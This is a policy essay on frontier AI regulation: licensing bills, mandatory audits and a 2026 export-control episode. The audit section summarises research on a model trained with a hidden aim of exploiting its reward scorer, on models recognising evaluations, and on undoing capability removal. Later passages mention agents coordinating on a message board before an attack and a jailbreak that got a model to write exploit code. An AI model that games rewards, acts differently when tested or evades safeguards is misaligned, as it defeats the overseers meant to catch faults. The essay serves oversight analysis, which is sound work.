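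Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, has proposed licensing AI companies as well as their riskiest systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), a company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter, and a new National AI Charter Authority would decide on charters for smaller companies. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years. High-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities and receive federal approval before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

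Many of the charter's conditions go well beyond safety testing. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and its board would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Jayapal's framework is a much more intrusive form of the entity-based regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed in a Carnegie Endowment paper (2025). The framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a bank that trains its own fraud detector would need a charter.

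Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would take the decision about the most dangerous systems away from regulators by permanently outlawing superintelligence. It would also temporarily pause advanced AI development. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the pause would last until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI risks, but Common Dreams (2026) reports that it would last until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. The second condition could take years longer to meet, since a new agency may need a long time to write its rules.

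The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research, to enter secured systems without authorization, and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. If meeting any one of these were enough, the ban would cover models that already exist. METR's researchers believe help from AI is a large part of why Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as a year ago, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If a model had to meet every criterion, the ban might apply only once it had become very difficult to enforce.

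In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would let the government stop a model at a much earlier stage than Anthropic had suggested in June. The June framework concerned deployment, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains. Under the November outline, regulators could also block training and internal use, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei nonetheless rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead.

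Under Amodei's proposal, a frontier company would assess a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), monitoring and security each time it started to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Before release, government agencies or third parties they license would test the model for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. An agency would also set capability thresholds, for which Amodei proposes no values, and could block a model that crossed one without matching improvements in safety.

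He would add a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successors, with an exception for safety work. If a developer produces a new generation every 180 days and would otherwise use each model from the first day, the wait removes between a third and a half of the time the model could contribute. If AI's help shortened the cycle to 90 days, a 90-day wait would remove all of it. The rule therefore becomes stricter as development speeds up. Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI considers the proposed waits too short.

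Anthropic has imposed a mild version of such a condition on itself. It moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January and will wait longer if its security and alignment work is unfinished, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It also now keeps new frontier models out of research on their successors for 14 days. So a check before training is at least feasible for a large developer. But Anthropic sets the standard, judges whether it has met it, and can drop the rule when a competitor pulls ahead.

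| Design | Who decides | On what evidence | What a refusal means | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield's registry | National registry | The developer's confidential disclosures | Commercial buyers must stop using the model | Academic proposal |
| China's filing | The CAC and its provincial offices | Self-assessment, test questions and officials' own tests | The service may not open to the public | In force |
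| Medicines in the US | The FDA | Controlled trials | The company may not sell the drug | In force for drugs |
| Jayapal's charters | Congress or a new authority for companies; federal government for high-risk systems | Charter conditions and tests in government facilities | The company may not operate, or the system may not launch | Framework; no bill introduced |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Congress, through the definition in the statute | Whether a system meets the definition | Permanent ban | Introduced in both houses; not law |
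| Amodei's outline | A qualified agency | Risk assessments and outside tests | No release, training or internal use | Essay; no bill |

The Sanders–Casar bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. So will the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would give the commerce secretary emergency powers but would not require licences. If the bills lapse, their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the new Congress, but Crowell & Moring consider the scope and timing of any law uncertain while a Republican holds the White House.

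### Objections to a power of refusal

There is no agreed test for whether a frontier model is safe. Developers and outside experts look for dangerous behaviour by red-teaming, which means attacking a model in every way they can think of. Hadfield describes current methods as largely ad hoc and constantly shifting. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, conclude that judging models case by case is bound to fail. They warn in Common Dreams that companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, argues in Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* that regulators cannot enforce capability thresholds until someone works out how to measure those capabilities.

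Supporters of licensing can reply that an authority doesn't need a complete theory of safety to refuse a licence. It can turn down a company that does a poor job of protecting its model weights, monitoring its agents or testing for known dangers. That would catch careless developers, but it would not show that a careful developer's model is safe. When safety remains uncertain, the result depends almost entirely on who bears the burden of proof. Licensing would amount to a ban if developers had to prove safety and no test could do so, but to little more than a register if regulators had to prove danger. According to Diario TI's summary, Amodei's outline would let regulators block "unacceptable" risks, and a bill based on it would need to assign that burden.

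A company can also prepare for a test without becoming safer. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify one that an uncooperative company couldn't easily game. Hadfield and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark suggest that governments set the outcomes and license competing private firms to devise the tests. A government might require, for example, that a model not increase the risk of a terrorist making a biological weapon beyond the risk from existing tools. The tests could then change faster than legislation. Someone would still have to check whether the tests measured that risk, and firms that compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient unless the government watches them closely.

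Critics also suspect that the leading companies want licensing in order to keep competitors out. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that regulation suited to laboratories with large legal teams lets incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers. High thresholds partly answer this objection. Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Very few start-ups would meet those thresholds. The objection applies more strongly to Jayapal's charters, because even small AI companies would need one, although her ownership limits would hurt the largest companies most.

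Anthropic's lobbying only partly supports the suspicion that licensing benefits incumbents. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says the one federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. If strict licensing benefited incumbents so much, one would expect Anthropic to have lobbied for it. The draft looks more like an attempt to limit the government's power to block models. A weak licence that every large company obtains could still help incumbents by reassuring customers at little cost.

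Political discretion seems to me a more serious worry than incumbency, and Jayapal's charters illustrate it best.

Her model is the national bank, but a Treasury office charters national banks using published criteria. Congress itself chartered the First and Second Banks of the United States. Renewal of the first charter failed by one vote in each house in 1811, and President Andrew Jackson vetoed renewal of the second in 1832 after a bitter political fight. An AI company that had to win a vote every ten years would have good reason to please politicians in ways unrelated to safety.

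A licensing agency can abuse its power. Le Pogam calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure, and complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it off. The usual protections are published criteria, written reasons, deadlines and a right of appeal to a court. Mynavi News reports that Amodei asks for blocking decisions to follow clear procedures. Companies face government discretion even without a licensing law. Critics described the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models, for example, as de facto licensing. A statute could narrow the government's discretion if it also barred the government from imposing such restrictions informally.

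Agencies may be too slow. The FDA aims to decide on a standard new drug within ten months of accepting the application, while Amodei estimates in WPXI that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A model could fall behind the frontier before a review of that length ended. The necessary institutions also barely exist, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a similar plan from OpenAI for listing obligations that depend on unstated prerequisites. If a law required tests before anyone could run them, developers would have to wait for approval or regulators would approve models without properly testing them.

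China's regulator cleared 238 services in a year, so an agency can work quickly when its questions are narrow and provincial offices share the work. Frontier models need deeper tests, but there are far fewer models to review, and requiring developers to notify the agency before training would give its staff months to prepare. Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens when the agency misses its deadline. Automatic approval would protect developers from delay but give them a reason to overwhelm the agency with paperwork. If the default were refusal, an underfunded agency could halt the industry just by falling behind.

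## Audits and outside evaluators

An agency needs evidence about an AI system to refuse a licence, and a court needs it to order a fix. Knowing who developed the system tells them whom to question, but the developer still decides how much to tell them. An audit is an outside check of a developer's practices or systems against a stated standard. A successful audit gives the regulator findings specific enough to act on, for example that the company promised to test whether each new model could help with biological weapons but skipped the test in March.

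### One audit from start to finish

Illinois is the first American state to require audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. The act requires every large frontier developer to have an audit each year from 1 January 2028, and it defines these companies with the same thresholds as New York.

In Illinois, auditors assess a developer mostly against its own safety framework, which must cover topics such as the protection of unreleased model weights. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says the audit covers compliance with the section of the law on these frameworks, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes a check against the whole act. On either reading, the law lists the topics a framework must address but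 does not set a maximum level of risk, so a developer could pass by promising a weak test and then running it.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* distinguishes "compliance assurance", which checks whether a developer follows its framework, from "adequacy assurance", which checks whether the framework is good enough. The Illinois audit mostly covers compliance. ARI would let private firms help with compliance assurance but would leave every judgement about adequacy to the government.

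The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The payment must not depend on the result, and neither can have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

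The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. But the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises, forbid copying, and restrict note-taking. An auditor who has to compare hundreds of pages of test records with a framework from memory will work slowly and probably miss things. The auditor and the developer may also disagree about whether the model's weights count as reasonably necessary.

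Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes the requirement that audits be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for company accounts, but frontier safety has very few that are generally accepted. The lead auditor signs a report that lists material departures from the rules, gives the reason for each and recommends improvements. The report also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority.

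Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send a redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, but DLA Piper finds that no state body has an explicit right to see it. The attorney general could probably demand it in a lawsuit, but would first have to suspect from the redacted copy that something was wrong.

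Only the attorney general can sue, seeking up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The larger amount is 0.6% of the revenue at which companies become subject to the audit requirement. Neither law firm mentions a duty to follow the auditor's recommendations, so a company could publish a bad report, change nothing and wait to see whether the attorney general acts.

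An annual audit is also slow compared with AI development. If an auditor examines the calendar year 2028 and delivers the report at the end of March 2029, the developer has until the end of April to publish it. If the developer skipped a test in January 2028, the public might not find out until 15 months later, and by then the company may have replaced the model twice.

### What auditors miss

Researchers usually distinguish three kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send questions to the model and read its answers. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and internal calculations. Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, such as training data, internal test results and conversations with staff. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that a thorough audit needs both white-box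 and outside-the-box access.

Audits can miss rare dangerous behavior. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one out of 10,000 ordinary requests. An auditor who sends 1,000 random requests has about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once, and would need about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance. If customers send the same model 100 million requests a day, it will misbehave about 10,000 times a day. Auditors can improve their odds by choosing requests carefully, but they have to guess which ones will trigger the behavior.

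*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein, Trenton Bricken and colleagues (2025), describes an experiment at Anthropic that compared auditors with different access. The researchers deliberately trained a model with the hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the automated system that scored its answers. They then asked four teams, who did not know the aim, to find out what was wrong. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all of them found the aim. The fourth could only question the model, and failed. Because only one team had restricted access, its failure might partly reflect skill or luck. All four teams had been told to look for a problem, which a real auditor would not know existed.

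White-box access also helps auditors check a developer's claim to have removed a dangerous ability, which is especially important for open-weight models. The ability may only be suppressed. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Zora Che, Casper, Robert Kirk and colleagues (2025) found that as few as 16 steps of further training could undo leading methods for removing knowledge. An auditor who could only question those models might have certified them as safe.

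Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham, Giles Edkins, Govind Pimpale and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could tell test conversations from ordinary ones far better than chance. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use. Auditors can partly make up for this by examining records of real use, but this again depends on the developer giving them access. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, because their behaviour is harder to understand.

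ARI wants government teams to test the models and other teams to inspect the developer, because each can catch a failure the other would miss. Tests can reveal that a model crossed a danger threshold and the developer did nothing about it, while an inspection can reveal that the developer never ran the test.

Evaluators embedded in a company over a long period could in principle see much more than one who visits once a year. ARI's inspection teams would work similarly, modelled on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same. It is unclear how far either company has carried out its pledge. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that OpenAI can open internal records to outsiders, but METR was studying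 one incident after the damage had occurred. Ideally, an embedded evaluator would have noticed the agents' message board before the agents attacked anyone.

This kind of access is useful only to the extent that evaluators are free to report what they find. If the contract forbids publication and contact with government, an evaluator who finds a serious fault can tell only the company, which can then fix the fault, ignore it or end the contract.

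### Who has to respond

California chose to regulate auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. The first requires anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 to register with the state (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law.

AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to describe any material gaps in the evidence, systems or access, so readers can tell whether a clean result came from a shallow audit. Where appropriate, the auditor also describes measures that would address each deficiency. But the report goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 does not penalise a company that ignores it. Its penalties apply to auditors. The state can remove an auditor from the register after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem, and can refer the case to the attorney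 general. Licensed accountants answer to the state's accountancy board instead.

The second bill, SB 813, creates a voluntary quality mark for auditors. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations". The agency will consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, employs people with enough expertise and manages its conflicts of interest. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. McNerney's office, calls this a first-in-the-nation framework for third-party assessment. But the law expressly does not require developers to hire one of these organisations. California's frontier AI law does not require an independent audit either, so these well-regulated auditors may have few mandatory audits to do.

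The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, relies on the companies throughout. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks it too.
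4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The committee is a sensible place to send a bad finding, because directors can overrule the staff who want to launch a product. But directors also answer to shareholders, and although President Trump called the Accord morally binding, it creates no legal duty to tell the public or a regulator what the auditor found. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the Accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to agree on standards.

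Audit firms have complained about the missing rules. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that careful auditors need protection from competitors who undercut them with poor work. Both writers work in the business and would profit from rules that favour established firms. Their concern is still reasonable, because without a standard for how much work an audit requires, a developer can satisfy the Accord with the cheapest one on offer.

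### Private certifiers

Some proposals would give private firms more power than an auditor has. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that the law require each developer to buy oversight from a private firm that the government licenses. The developer picks the firm, which writes detailed rules, inspects the developer and can penalise it. The government sets the outcomes that the firm's clients must achieve, checks whether they achieve them, and can revoke the firm's licence if they do not. In her recent overview, Hadfield presents the idea as a way to draw private investment and innovation into regulation.

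This works best when the government can measure outcomes often. It could notice fairly soon that one firm's clients have more data leaks than another's. Comparing how well firms prevent catastrophes is much harder because catastrophes are rare. Suppose careless oversight doubles the yearly chance of a disaster from 0.1% to 0.2%. Over ten years, the chance of seeing no disaster is 99% with the careful firm and 98% with the careless one, so both will almost certainly look equally good. The government would have to judge the firms on tests and near misses, which requires some of the expertise it hoped to buy.

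Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that developers could opt in to oversight by a private body that the government has authorised. If the body certified that a developer met a heightened standard of care, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the model could not sue the developer in tort, the area of law that covers most injury claims. This protection is the incentive to seek certification, and it would not extend to civil rights or consumer protection law. Several bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, and the proposal includes safeguards against their competing by lowering their standards.

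Protection from misuse lawsuits gives a developer a financial reason to cooperate. If it expects those lawsuits to cost $200 million a year, it would spend $20 million to meet a certifier's conditions. A bad finding then hurts the developer immediately, because it loses the protection or never gets it. But a developer has little reason to join if it expects few lawsuits, for example because victims can't trace the harm to its model. And when a certifier approves a careless developer, the people harmed by misuse lose a legal claim they would otherwise have had.

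California considered a similar exchange and dropped it. California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, as the bill's source. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, an early version might have protected developers of certified models in civil lawsuits. The version Newsom signed makes an audit under a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can show the jury its audit, but the jury can still decide that the audit was poor or that the company should have done more.

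The designs compare as follows:

| Design | Who picks the auditor | What the auditor checks against | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Mainly the developer's own framework | Published summary; the attorney general may sue |
| California AB 1405 | Audited company | Recognised industry standards, where they exist | The company receives suggested fixes; this law sets no penalty for ignoring them |
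| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Standards identified with the state | No required response; a court may consider the audit |
| White House Accord | Developer | The developer's own controls | A board committee should ensure a fix |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges | Developer | No legal standard | Whatever the company and evaluator have agreed |
| Regulatory markets | Developer, from a licensed list | Outcomes set by government | The private regulator can penalise the developer |
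| Certification for legal protection | Developer, from an authorised list | A heightened standard of care | No protection from misuse lawsuits |

DLA Piper reports that a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large frontier developers, and that the FRONTIER Act would impose separate duties on evaluators.

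### Two tests of audit laws

In every design in the table, the developer picks its own auditor. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when somebody else does. The state required certain polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with 473 factories. They left 240 under the old system and moved the other 233, chosen at random, to a new one:

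- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent engineers re-measured a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit, which suggests that auditors were inventing convenient numbers rather than measuring badly. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a non-compliant factory as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people.

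The factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate drop relative to the normal spread between factories. They fell because the state regulator could act on what it learned and close the worst offenders.

The trial is strong evidence that how a client hires and pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports. It doesn't show how much each reform contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. AI audits are also harder to re-check than chimney emissions, for which two engineers with the same instrument should get nearly the same reading. Two competent AI auditors might honestly disagree about whether a company's safety testing was adequate. Still, Illinois has kept the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, in which the client chooses and pays the auditor, and has not added random re-checks. Its ban on result-based payment does little to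 reduce the client's influence, since an auditor who wants to be rehired next year already knows which result the client prefers.

New York City tested whether companies would have audits done at all. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated hiring tools must have had an independent bias audit within the past year and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool.

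Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, sent 155 student investigators to the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13. The 373 employers for which they found no audit report did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law or is ignoring the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

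The city did little to check whether companies complied. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, New York State's comptroller (2025) reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law because rejected applicants rarely know that software made the decision. Employers with bad audit results also have a reason not to publish them, since applicants could use the figures in a discrimination lawsuit.

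Illinois avoids part of this problem. Its compute and revenue thresholds leave companies much less room to decide that the law does not apply to them. The attorney general can easily check whether a handful of well-known companies have each published a report, but checking the quality of those reports will be much harder.

### Keeping auditors independent

Critics of private auditing expect auditors to become dependent on the companies they audit, and Gujarat is an extreme example. The danger may be greater in frontier AI because there are so few clients. If five developers need audits and each pays the same, a firm that audits all five and does no other work gets 20% of its income from each. A firm that audits only two gets half its income from each, and could go out of business if one left over an honest report.

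To reduce this dependence, ARI proposes that developers pay into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the verifiers. The rules would also cap the share of a verifier's revenue that can come from a single developer, require verifiers to rotate, and restrict moves between verifiers, government teams and developers. The cap would depend on the size of the market. This is necessary because a verifier with five equal clients would get 20% of its verification revenue from each, so a 10% cap would exclude it unless it had a large business elsewhere.

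At first, government staff would do all the examinations. Later, a developer would also choose an accredited verifier for each type of risk. In the last phase, the government would assign a second verifier and still do some of the examinations itself. A marked difference between two assessments would trigger a review. This gives the developer's chosen verifier a reason to be honest, because an unusually lenient report would stand out. The arrangement resembles the Gujarat reforms, with the second verifier in the role of the engineers who repeated the measurements. The arrangement would fail if both verifiers used the same weak tests.

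California's AB 1405 relies on rules of conduct instead. An auditor may not audit systems it helped to build, and may not assign anyone who worked for the developer on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. The auditor's employees may not negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit. An earlier draft would have banned them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final law lets them accept one as soon as the audit ends. An employee who hopes for a much better paid job at the developer may therefore be lenient without discussing the job during the audit.

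Assigning auditors centrally raises problems in frontier AI that it did not raise in Gujarat. Few firms are competent to do the work, so a random draw might send a biology specialist to examine cybersecurity. An assigned auditor may also have just come from a competitor and know about its research. Similar concerns arose in Illinois, even though developers there choose their own auditors. The X Radio reports that amendments to SB 315 clarified auditors' qualifications and the protection of proprietary information after Anthropic and others raised concerns. Accrediting auditors by type of risk, as ARI proposes, would help ensure competence, and confidentiality rules would help protect developers' research.

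Government examiners are scarce. They do not need to please a client, but they may want a job with the developer later, and politicians can pressure them. ARI thinks the government can build the necessary expertise but probably can't examine every developer and every risk continuously, so it expects the government to need private help eventually. ARI would give private verifiers some protection from lawsuits while government staff examine the same risks, and reduce that protection once the public depends mainly on the verifiers' work.

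A regulator could also test the auditors directly, as Anthropic tested its four teams. It could have a laboratory train a model with a known fault, then give the model to each accredited firm and see which firms find the fault. This would measure skill and effort without waiting for a disaster, although a firm that recognised the test might work harder than it does for paying clients. Placing the model among ordinary assignments would make the test harder to recognise, but a developer would have to agree to present the model as its own.

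## Export controls on AI models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department got Anthropic to switch off two models in one evening by sending it a letter under export law, whereas an annual audit can take more than a year to reveal a skipped safety test. Congress wrote that law to keep sensitive goods and know-how from foreign adversaries. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knows of no earlier case in which the government used the law against a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

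### From a list of goods to a letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian products that also have military uses. It keeps a list of commodities, software and technology, each with a code. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the code, the destination, the recipient and what the recipient will do with the item. A company might be free to ship a certain machine tool to Canada but need a licence to ship it to China. To get the licence, the company applies to BIS, and the State, Defense and Energy departments also review the application.

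Something can count as an export without leaving the country. If an American firm shows controlled technical drawings to a Chinese engineer at its office in Ohio, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a "deemed export".

The list can miss a new product, and changing it means writing a rule that applies to everyone. An is-informed letter is quicker. To issue one, BIS needs only a reason and a company to send it to. The letter tells the company that a specified export now needs a licence, and the duty starts when the company receives it. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that these letters don't necessarily go through the interagency process used for licences.

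### The abandoned control on weights

BIS had first tried to control AI models in the usual way, by adding a new code to its control list. Its AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. The code for weights, 4E091, covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Faegre Drinker, 2025). It excluded open-weight models, which anyone abroad can already download.

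The rule controlled copies of a model's weights but not use of the model. Sending the weights of a covered model to a data centre abroad could have required a licence. A French company querying the same model on a server in Virginia would have received only answers, and BIS did not then treat sending those answers as an export.

Companies were supposed to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. The announcement did not repeal the rule, and Pillsbury, a law firm, describes companies having to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring it. BIS formally rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026 and deleted code 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). So when Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, it still had a published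 control on model weights, with a numerical threshold, that it had decided not to enforce.

### The order of 2 June

President Trump set up a different procedure on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, whose text appears in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told several agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies would also design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

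- ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners;
- choose those partners together with the government.

A May draft allowed up to 90 days of access, though some industry officials wanted only 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final version also added the commerce secretary to the officials the agencies must consult.

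Trump's order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or clearance before release, yet ten days later Anthropic needed a licence. The licence requirement did not legally conflict with the order, because that sentence limits only what officials can do under that section, and Commerce was relying on older powers. But a developer who read the order on 2 June could reasonably have concluded that cooperation was optional.

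### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed some of its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one.

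Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to *Washington Pulled the Plug on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models* (Paganini, 2026). Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, including its own foreign employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports.

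Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. A network address shows a user's rough location, not their citizenship. Even checking passports would not have been enough, because US export rules generally do not treat green-card holders as foreign persons. Many requests also come from other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig warns that a firm could unknowingly make a deemed export if one of its internal tools automatically passed a foreign employee's request to a restricted model. That evening Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including the Americans who were still allowed to use them. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

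Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number of partners at over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could approve its users by name.

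To bring back Fable 5, Anthropic trained a better classifier to target the behaviour described in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than the previous one. When it blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department testing body, evaluated both the old and new safeguards.

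On 30 June Lutnick announced that the controls "are withdrawn", citing BIS's evaluation of the risks the two models "now presented" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

### Was the bypass dangerous?

Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which carried a Reuters report on the letter. He did not explain what made the restrictions necessary. Officials gave some of the reasons anonymously in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. They claimed that the bypass gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced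 model, and a senior official blamed Anthropic for not taking seriously enough the government's request to fix it.

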